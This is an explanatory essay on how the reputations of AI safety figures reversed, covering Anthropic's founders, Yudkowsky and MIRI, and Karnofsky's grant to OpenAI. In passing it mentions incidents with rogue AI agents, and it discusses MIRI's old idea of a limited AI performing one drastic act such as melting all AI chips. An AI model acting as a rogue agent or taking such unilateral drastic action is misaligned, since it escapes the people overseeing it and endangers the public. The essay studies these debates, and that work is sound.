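# How the reputations of AI safety figures have reversed, and what that implies for credit today

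## What it means for a safety figure's reputation to reverse

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Since about 2000, fairly few people have warned of that danger, paid for research on it, or founded companies in the hope of building AI more carefully than others would. Several won praise for something they did and later drew blame for it, or the reverse, sometimes from the same people.

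The founders of Anthropic are a recent example of such a reversal. Seven OpenAI employees left to start the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. For most of the next five years, people working on AI safety were among Anthropic's closest allies (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). By November 2026, when its shares began trading, some prominent figures in the field saw it as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

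A change like this is a reputational reversal, in which a named audience goes from mainly praising someone to mainly blaming them for the same act or career, or the other way round. Anyone who says that one has happened must identify the person, the act, the audience, and the audience's earlier and later verdicts. Here the people are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and their co-founders, the act is leaving OpenAI to start a competing lab, and the audience is the people who work on AI safety. That audience welcomed the act in the early years and was hostile in late 2026.

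It is easy to mistake which act is being judged. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and removed a promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell short. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists that revision among the complaints of November. Someone who condemns it is judging a 2026 decision, and may still think the founders were right to leave OpenAI. Criticism of military work also concerns recent conduct, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned such work and gradually came to seek it between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). New conduct does belong in a verdict on a whole career, but a critic who is judging the whole career should say so.

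First verdicts are also more mixed than people remember. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a central paradox at a safety-first company, whose leaders believed they had to build advanced models to learn how to make them safe. The worry that later turned allies into critics was already in print while people were still praising the company.

### Four audiences

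The safety community consists of the researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing AI catastrophes. Many of them have ties to the web forum LessWrong or to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. Members of the community disagree with one another. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, cites a debate between two safety commentators who both thought the fears of Anthropic's staff were sincere. Liron Shapira thought sincerity made things worse, because people who believe AI is that dangerous and build it anyway give everyone else permission to build it too. Rob Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, though he would prefer that nobody work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

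The AI industry is a separate audience, and it split early. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction in May 2023, no leader from Meta signed it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had recently written that AI researchers mostly respond to such prophecies by "face palming", according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*.

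Government officials have criticized the same company for the opposite reason. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit the company. Within about a year, Anthropic's leaders were blamed in Washington for exaggerating the danger and in San Francisco for pressing ahead despite it. Officials also disagree among themselves. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not join it, while the New York legislator Alex Bores complained that technology companies ask for restraint in public and pay lobbyists to prevent it.

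The public mostly worries about things other than uncontrollable AI. In Anthropic's survey of Americans from late 2025, 64 per cent worried that AI would displace jobs, and respondents brought up criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". A founder could lose the whole safety community's support over the risk of uncontrollable AI, and most voters would have no strong view about it.

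Some evidence of a reversal is hard to interpret because it comes from a mixed audience. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement on 18 November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Mint noted that its backers included people who want AI slowed and people who want it faster, and a co-founder of the rival company xAI signed it. Only the signers who once trusted Anthropic have reversed their view, and The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) observed that the company had alienated some people who once trusted it.

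### What can change while the act stays the same

A reputation can reverse because facts come out late. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or admitting that the agreements existed, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, since updated). Someone who admired OpenAI's leaders in 2023 and stopped admiring them in June 2024 may have kept the same values and only learned about the agreements in between.

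Results come later still. Anthropic began as a group of researchers with a safety team and no product. By Nolan's account, it closed its first day of trading at a value of about $1.76 trillion, and it had more than 5,000 employees. Some results count in the founders' favour. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy probably influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted comparable rules within about a year. An observer in 2021 could have feared the commercial growth or hoped for the policy influence, but could not have known that either would happen.

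A reputation can also reverse because people change the standard they judge it by, even when no new facts emerge. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, divides the safety community into two camps in a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. One camp holds that superintelligence is coming regardless, so its own company or country had better build it first. The other holds that nobody should race towards it. A person who moves from the first camp to the second will think worse of Anthropic's founding without having learned anything new about it.

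People seldom say which of the three changed their judgment, and often more than one did. A rough test is to hold two of them constant. If a critic praised the founding of Anthropic in 2021 and now says it was wrong even given what people knew then, the critic's standard has changed. If the critic would have no complaint had Anthropic stayed small and harmless, the judgment depends on the outcome.

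This test separates two ways of judging an act, which philosophers and economists call *ex ante* and *ex post*. An ex ante judgment considers what the person could have known when acting, while an ex post judgment considers what happened afterwards. A surgeon who picks the operation with the best odds but loses the patient chose well ex ante, even though the result was bad ex post. People switch between them without noticing, which psychologists study as outcome bias and hindsight bias.

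### Capabilities, acceleration and the road not taken

Most complaints about safety-minded people who build AI are ultimately about *acceleration*, which means making more capable AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. *Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it. Each month that powerful systems arrive early leaves one month less to learn how to control them. 80,000 Hours judges that the great majority of jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their day, probably accelerate progress, and calls this simple argument very powerful.

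It then raises two complications. If AI research slowed while computing power kept growing, progress might later come in a more abrupt and dangerous burst. And if an unusually responsible lab exists, moving fast might let it keep more careless ones from setting the pace. The overall recommendation on working at these companies is "it's complicated".

"Sooner than it otherwise would" implies a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the person had acted differently. If another company would have built the same models a few weeks later, the founders of Anthropic changed little by building them, for better or worse. Job-seekers make a smaller version of this argument when they say that someone else would take the post anyway. 80,000 Hours doubts the argument for three reasons. A job offer suggests that the candidate would do the work better than the runner-up, high pay and quick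 hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, and the effect of replacing one person with another is usually too hard to model to rely on.

Counterfactuals about whole companies are even harder to assess. In a spring 2024 LessWrong thread, *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, one participant guessed that Anthropic's release of its Claude 3 models would bring OpenAI's next models forward by about three months. Another thought the release was fine and that most AI safety people were confused about the effects of such releases. Neither had a measurement to support their view. Judgments of Anthropic at the time rested partly on such guesses, which is one reason they could change so much.

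### How anyone can tell where a person stands

Dated public statements are the best evidence of reputation because they record who judged whom and when. They do not show what the speaker says in private or to other audiences. A participant in the *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* thread suspected Anthropic of presenting itself as powerful to investors and as careful to safety researchers, and asked how the community could deal with the company without having to trust it.

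Open letters gather many people's statements at once, but people can sign the same wording for different reasons. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, contrasted two letters from that spring. The first, whose signers included Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, called for a six-month halt to developing next-generation systems. The second was a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and proposed no particular policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) could therefore list the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who founded modern AI. Signers could agree that extinction was possible while disagreeing about who was making it more likely.

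A missing name proves little either. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* reports that the organisers of a later statement supporting such a ban found that some safety researchers agreed with it but declined to sign. A signature can also seem at odds with the signer's job. In July 2026 staff of the frontier labs called for tools to slow the automation of AI research. A copy of the list made on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 533 of them from Anthropic and 267 anonymous; Fortune (2026) later put the total above 1,300. Dario Amodei signed, and four months later critics accused his company of racing to automate AI research.

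Resigning means giving up a job, so it is stronger evidence of someone's views than a signature. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, but added that Anthropic was trying its best, and stayed. A count of departures would therefore leave out Hubinger, even though his view of the danger was much the same as Coxon's. The silence of people who had left OpenAI was even weaker evidence before May 2024, because many of them had signed non-disparagement agreements.

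Appointments and funding are easy to date, but it is also easy to read too much into them. A safety researcher may join a lab because it worries them, and 80,000 Hours thinks such a person can reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall. The people giving endorsements also overlap with the people receiving them. The same 80,000 Hours article discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity's largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. That does not discredit the article's advice, but an endorsement from within such a small circle is weaker evidence than one from someone outside it.

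Expert grades look more objective. In December 2024, Anthropic got a C in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index and ranked first of six companies, as Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported. In July 2026 the institute gave it a C+, again ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the small rise means little because the categories changed between editions. That November Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. These positions are compatible, since a panel can rank a company above its rivals and still think none of them should be doing what they do.

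### Polls on the labs

A good survey of the safety community would settle a lot. *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* comes closest to asking the question directly, since readers could agree or disagree that Anthropic's "counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation". The wording is careful. It compares the actual world with one that lacks Anthropic, sets harm against benefit, and weighs possible outcomes by their probability. But the organisers wanted topics for debate, and anyone reading the forum could vote or add a proposition, so the votes may not represent the community. On the narrower claim that releasing Claude 3 had increased AI risk, a participant remarked that many voters disagreed. Yet one commenter who did not put much blame on Claude 3 still thought that Anthropic as a whole had done a lot of harm by driving an arms race.

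Other polls asked about individuals. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, run on the effective altruism movement's forum in August 2025, one respondent accepted doing safety work at a safer lab, rejected investing in AI companies, and was unsure about safety work at a less safe lab. Another expected a safety-minded person to do net good even at a less safe lab. For *Anonymous advice*, the charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and eleven answered. One wrote that the main effect of such work is "to hasten the destruction of everything", and another that the line between capabilities and safety is often too fuzzy to be useful. The charity had picked people it knew to disagree, so the replies show the range of opinion but are little evidence of how many people hold each view.

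AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers generally do not see capabilities work and alignment work as mutually exclusive, which suggests that only a minority of them hold the harsher view. But samples in this field are small, and the results depend on who is asked. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 experts, none of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in the field and among the most pessimistic. Claims that "the safety community" has turned on someone usually rest on letters, resignations and forum posts, and deserve about as much confidence as those sources do.

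### Dates from 2000 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings the risk to a wide readership |
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI as a non-profit |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announces a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky joins its board |
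| June 2017 | Paul Christiano and colleagues publish a method for training AI on human preferences |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| November 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March to May 2023 | Musk and others call for a six-month halt; lab heads sign the extinction statement |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
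| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
| May 2024 | Senior safety staff leave OpenAI; a public outcry ends its non-disparagement agreements |
| October 2025 | David Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause on its own |
| July 2026 | Lab employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
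| 18–19 November 2026 | Critics publish the statement against Anthropic; its shares begin trading the next day, and protesters gather outside its headquarters |

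## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the early advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught American AI researcher and writer. Since the early 2000s he has argued that an AI far smarter than people would probably kill everyone unless its makers first worked out how to give it goals compatible with human survival. He co-founded the institute now called MIRI, and his essays attracted many of LessWrong's first readers. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made a similar case in *Superintelligence*.

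Most people who heard these advocates before about 2015 dismissed their warnings as speculation. As AI improved, some of the doubters credited them with foresight. The harshest judgment, that the advocates inspired people to build AI, comes mostly from those who share their fears. All three views still have supporters.

### A sceptic who changed his mind

Dylan Matthews reached two of the verdicts himself. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he went to Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. He thought of effective altruists as people who paid for bednets and campaigned for cage-free eggs, but at the conference he found them talking about AI. Bostrom and Nate Soares of MIRI were on the headline panel with Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

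Matthews wrote in Vox that he had come away worried. He feared that a movement that could do great good for the poorest people and for animals was losing itself in speculation about a technology that did not exist. He also objected to an argument behind some of the enthusiasm, that if the future may hold an enormous number of people, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh saving many lives now. Matthews replied that a wizard could use the same reasoning to demand ten dollars for a spell against extinction. Many experts shared his doubts, including Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, who compared the fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

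Matthews withdrew the criticism eleven years later in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). He wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

Matthews credits the people he met in 2015 with a fairly narrow set of views. They were open to the idea that AI could matter enormously, would probably improve quickly, and had a significant chance of upending social, political and economic life. They also thought preparing for this was among the most important things a person could do with a career. He adds that people from this circle have forecast well since. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions in late 2024 about AI in 2025; their main error was expecting AI companies to earn much less than they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026, and Matthews thought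 the real figure was heading for $650–700 billion.

His admission of error is limited. He does not think his mistake was failing to adopt the advocates' exact view of how dangerous AI was or how it ranked among good causes, since they never agreed on one. He still finds speculation about the far future "fraught with difficulties", even though it worked "shockingly well" in this case. He doubts forecasts of 30 per cent annual economic growth and does not expect AI-directed robot factories in the desert any time soon. He also stands by his point about the wizard, which was an objection to acting on tiny probabilities. He thinks it no longer applies to AI because the probability of world-changing AI stopped looking tiny.

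He changed his mind mostly because of how events turned out. In 2015 nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But he also changed what he counts as evidence. He had taken the silence of computer scientists, banks and insurers as a sign that nothing much was coming, and he now thinks they are worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had assumed. People have reason to avoid admitting a public mistake, which counts in the retraction's favour. However, he discloses that he made it while employed by the funder once called Open Philanthropy, a major backer of AI safety work.

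The retraction is good evidence that the advocates foresaw powerful AI, but it has little bearing on Yudkowsky's further claim that such AI will kill everyone. Matthews illustrates the advocates' success with three careers. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks, then co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell is responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model, Claude. Buck Shlegeris founded the research group Redwood Research. Someone who thinks Anthropic is making a catastrophe more likely would count Olah's and Askell's careers as failures.

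### From warning to laboratory

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of the third verdict in a post on 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces. "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else," he wrote, referring to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything a human mind can. He said Yudkowsky had drawn many people to the subject, Altman included, and had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start openai".

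Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) relays a press article whose writer suspected Altman was trolling, since Yudkowsky had by then lost nearly all hope that humanity would handle AI responsibly. Altman may also have been partly sincere. He thought at the time that the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and develop gradually, so he didn't consider it an insult to say someone had accelerated it.

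His claim about DeepMind is the best supported. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) cites an article saying that a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 introduced Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, to the idea of AGI. At the time, Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible because he assumed it would have good values by default. He came to see the danger only over the next few years.

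By 2010 Yudkowsky believed AI was dangerous, but he helped DeepMind anyway. Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. Millicosm's *Book Review* takes this sequence from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 80 people, also reports the introduction. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, went to a cocktail party at Thiel's house hoping to win him over through their shared love of chess. Thiel and his firm soon invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor.

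It is unclear how much the introduction mattered. Hassabis later recalled that finding the first money was "very hard", and Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026) lists good reasons for an investor to refuse, starting with the lack of any product or revenue. Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel, writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement counted for a lot and that Yudkowsky had never recommended a company to Thiel before. But Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so he would probably have looked for another way to reach him. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* reports that by late 2012 Thiel had declined to invest further because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. Google, which bought the company for $650 million, funded its later growth.

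The evidence that the introduction happened is therefore strong. The evidence that DeepMind would have started later or smaller without it is moderate, and there is almost none about how much that would have delayed AGI. Yudkowsky's motive is also unclear, and Dai found no explanation when he searched online.

*Superintelligence* influenced Musk less than its reputation suggests. He recommended the book in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but by then he had been frightened of AI for about two years. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch at SpaceX in about 2012, where Musk said he meant to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk was speechless, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. He tried to buy the company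 in early 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out. By the time he helped start OpenAI in late 2015, he was angry at having lost DeepMind to Google and had fallen out with Google's Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have strengthened a conviction Musk already had, and it gave him a philosopher to cite, but the man who first alarmed him was already building AGI. There is a better case that Bostrom influenced Altman, who recommended the book on his blog in early 2015 as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

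Altman has first-hand knowledge of the decision to start OpenAI, but he was writing seven years later about a critic and had a stake in the story. Smoking Robot says he was hitting back at someone who had more or less blamed him and his peers for humanity's approaching end. The post is good evidence that Yudkowsky got Altman and others interested in AGI, and fair evidence that he influenced OpenAI's founding. Nothing supports the claim that he did "more than anyone else" to bring AGI closer. Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed in 2012 how well neural networks could recognise objects, and it is hard to see how essays and introductions did more than that.

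People have since quoted the post as praise. In *The end is nigh*, Alton mentions it alongside the DeepMind introduction to show why readers should not dismiss Yudkowsky as they would most doomsayers.

### Yudkowsky's own view

Yudkowsky never regarded OpenAI as an achievement. According to Digital Wala India, he recalled on a podcast in early 2023 that he had cried alone late at night after its creation and thought that humanity would "not rise above". That March, in the Time essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke it. He had declined to sign that month's letter in favour of a six-month halt because he thought its demands were too modest. When a reporter raised the essay at a White House briefing, people in the room laughed.

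Yudkowsky's fullest answer to the charge that he started the race is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Soares and published in September 2025. They acknowledge that MIRI had "downstream effects that we now regard with ambivalence or regret". They state as fact that MIRI introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference it organised. They report Altman's credit more cautiously, as something he "once claimed". *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes this passage but treats its wording as too mild, preferring "backfired spectacularly".

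Critics disagreed sharply about the book. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the New York Times, according to the Wikipedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Guardian made it a book of the day, and the New Yorker listed it among the year's best. Lawfare's reviewer thought the central thesis "remains unproven" because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists, all of which are unsettled.

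The book's tone divided the advocates as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts MIRI with incrementalists, who think moderate language keeps academia, industry and government willing to talk to them. MIRI's leaders think the public is tired of cautious phrasing and may respond to an unambiguous case. Yudkowsky said in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) that somebody had to say what was happening and "then see how the world responds".

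A year later, the warnings were getting somewhat more response. After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the lab employees' call for a possible slowdown and a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. It added that it had been warning of extinction for over two decades and that policymakers had only recently noticed. Outsiders who used to laugh were now listening, but some old allies had started to re-examine MIRI's past.

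### Whether MIRI meant to build it too

The early advocates are harder to defend if they meant to compete to build AI as well as warn about it. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and a veteran of these debates, maintains that MIRI was itself in the race. Dai says that in about 2013 it planned to build a world-altering "Friendly AI", meaning one with goals that are safe for humanity.

He thinks people could have seen at the time that the plan was bad, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. MIRI was relying on its own novel philosophy of value. A small team could never have found every hidden safety problem, so it would never have had good enough grounds to switch the system on. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was cautious enough to stop, and reckless if it wasn't. Success would have given a few people power over the world, which most of the world would have refused them.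 The plan also predictably drew in others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it harder for anyone urging a pause to get attention.

There is good evidence that the plan existed. A commenter on Dai's post quotes a video posted in 2011, in which Yudkowsky describes his job as working out how to build a friendly AI and then building one, explaining that "someone has to do it" and that "'someone' is us."

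Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, remembers MIRI differently. In about a decade of spending time with its researchers, he saw them trying to make technical progress on alignment, build a research field and improve the judgment of key decision-makers. He grants that he knows less about the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential. Jessica Taylor, who worked there in the mid-2010s, recalls talk of using a limited AI for one drastic act, such as melting all the world's AI chips, but leaves open whether MIRI expected to do this itself. After talking to both, Dai removed a phrase about taking over the world. The accounts are compatible if, as several participants believe, MIRI gave up its larger ambition between about 2014 and 2016.

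In 2026 Dai put the same criticism to Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Ngo sets out the major role that alignment researchers played in advancing AI capabilities in *What just happened?*, but he defended MIRI, arguing that its plan was one that fails harmlessly. MIRI planned to start by solving the basic theory of how agents reason and pursue goals. It did not pour money and computing power into systems it did not understand, so nothing dangerous existed when the theory proved too hard.

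Dai attributes that to luck. In a comment on his own post, he wrote that Yudkowsky's ideas were far from working, and that if they had almost worked, "MIRI itself had a high chance of destroying the world". He and Ngo disagree about whether a small, confident team would have known when to stop. Some evidence favours Ngo. Years earlier Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in these debates, had predicted that a well-run team would abandon any design it could not show to be safe, and Habryka thinks MIRI later did this. But a team that is far from success gives up little by stopping, so this is weak evidence of what MIRI would have done if it had been close.

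MIRI's plan to build AI probably did less to cause the race than Dai suggests. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who answered Dai at length, argues that the plan was separate from Yudkowsky's talks and the introductions he made to investors, since either could have happened without the other. Byrnes also guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to get nowhere, since DeepMind took a very different technical route. If so, DeepMind had little reason to hurry to beat MIRI.

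### Whether it was worse to be right

The blogger henryaj replied to Matthews's retraction in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), which compares AI safety with virology. Scientists were right that viruses could be extremely dangerous, but some did laboratory work that made viruses even more dangerous, and this plausibly caused the COVID-19 pandemic. (The pandemic's origin remains in dispute.) Similarly, many effective altruists who feared AI ended up in key roles at the companies building it, where they helped invent the methods that made language models useful and worth scaling up.

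The lab-leak comparison is a much stronger criticism of people who built AI systems than of Yudkowsky. If a laboratory leaked a virus, the fault would lie with those who ran and approved the experiment, and hardly with everyone who had said that viruses kill. henryaj names Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who developed AI systems, whereas Yudkowsky trained no large model. A critic who blames him for his warnings has to show that they led others to build AI and that he should have expected this.

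Warnings about AI could have encouraged people to build it. Anyone who hears that AI may become powerful enough to end the world also learns that it may become extraordinarily powerful, and that it would be bad to let the wrong person have it first. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* parodies people who conclude that anything so dangerous must be exciting and valuable, so they need to build it before someone else does. OpenAI's founders reasoned somewhat like this about Google.

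It is less clear whether the advocates should have expected this. Even Dai, one of the most persistent critics of Yudkowsky's institute, urged it in 2004 to put more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI. Ngo does not much blame MIRI for courting Silicon Valley in the early years, because evidence that this was backfiring took time to accumulate. That excuse is weaker after OpenAI's founding in 2015.

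A critic also needs to name something better the advocates could have done. henryaj suggests secrecy, as practised by Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard withheld his findings and urged colleagues not to spread the idea, and he pressed the US government to build the weapon only when Germany seemed to be doing so. But Szilard had a specific technical result to hide, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom had a general argument, some of which the writer Vernor Vinge had published in 1993. They also could not recruit researchers to a problem they refused to describe.

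Byrnes sees a strong initial case that raising the alarm brought AGI closer, but he weighs this against the research field that the alarm helped create. He has mixed feelings about the balance, but thinks that by default it is right to tell people when their lives are at risk. That seems a sound rule for warnings, and under it Yudkowsky deserves little blame for having been correct. The introduction to Thiel is harder to defend, because it gave practical help to a company that meant to build AGI when Yudkowsky already thought AGI might kill everyone, and he could easily have withheld that help.

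The advocates' defenders can also reply that AI was coming anyway, which is hard to deny for neural networks in general. In 2012 Hinton and his two students put themselves up for auction. Metz and colleagues report that Baidu, Google, Microsoft and, briefly, DeepMind bid for them, and that Google won at $44 million. Those companies were responding to results that anyone could see. Scientists also had their own motives. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes an exchange in which Bostrom asked Hinton why he did the research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

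The reply is weaker on timing and on how many companies joined in. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer is unconvinced, because Altman and Musk seem to have started it for reasons unrelated to China, and because states more hostile to each other than America and China have agreed on nuclear treaties. henryaj doubts that anyone else was ready to spend millions on training language models when OpenAI did, but concedes that the counterfactual is unknown.

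If the reply is right and the technology would have arrived on much the same schedule anyway, the advocates deserve neither the accusation nor Altman's compliment about having done the most to accelerate it. They would still deserve the credit Matthews gives them for foreseeing it.

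## Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as funders

Nobody can measure how much Yudkowsky's talks and introductions hastened AI. Funding is easier to trace because a grant or share purchase has a date and an amount, and the funder has often stated a reason. People still disagree about the funders, though. Holden Karnofsky lost standing with part of the safety community as the lab he had backed changed. Jaan Tallinn later publicly questioned his own strategy, and Sam Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud.

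### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky then ran, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI was then a non-profit little more than a year old. Under the arrangement, Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

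The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to OpenAI, one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It reasoned that safety researchers would need somewhere to work with the best systems, and that a leading lab could make their subject respectable. It also thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research.

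The forecast about OpenAI's importance was very good and far from obvious in 2017. But a reader could have spotted two weaknesses in the reasoning at the time. First, the foundation did not discuss whether its money might make dangerous AI arrive sooner, and it thought general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial on its own. Second, it relied on a very small circle of people. It chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the two labs worth approaching largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

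To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties itself. It also said that before any renewal of the grant, it would ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

### How the criticism hardened

People on LessWrong complained about the grant as soon as it appeared. Some thought the money should have gone to MIRI, and some did not trust Karnofsky's judgment about AI. One commenter objected that the foundation was in effect valuing his presence on the board at millions of dollars. Another thought the seat was a sensible precaution for a donor who could not tell whether AI labs did more good than harm. The community never generally praised the grant, so Karnofsky's reputation has fallen less than the harshest later posts suggest.

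After ChatGPT, the argument shifted to whether the grant had sped up AI. On the effective altruism movement's forum in 2023, a supporter and a critic debated this using percentages they had made up. The supporter called the grant quite likely the foundation's best, because it had bought influence over a leading lab. The critic replied that a contribution of even 0.001 per cent to the race could outweigh that. The supporter thought a contribution that small would be well worth it if it made OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, though he also thought people from the movement who went to work there had sped AI up by far more than the money did. The critic guessed that the harm from a 0.1 per cent speed-up would outweigh the benefit of the extra focus, but admitted that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

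How good the 2017 grant to OpenAI looked kept changing with the company's later behaviour. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to alignment research over four years, and one participant declared that the grant had proved worthwhile. Another pointed out that a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be a tiny fraction of what it had by 2027. On the evening of 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a participant wrote that the grant still seemed like a good bet, but worried that Altman might come back and remove the safety-minded directors. That is roughly what happened, and by the end of the week the case for the grant looked much worse.

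The harshest criticism came from a LessWrong user who wrote in 2024 that nobody involved in recommending the grant, naming Karnofsky and Christiano, should be allowed near decisions about AI safety again. The user argued that OpenAI was now putting capabilities ahead of safety, and that this had always been the likely outcome because organisations seldom turn down huge profits and power. The user also argued that people who face no consequences for terrible decisions have too little at stake.

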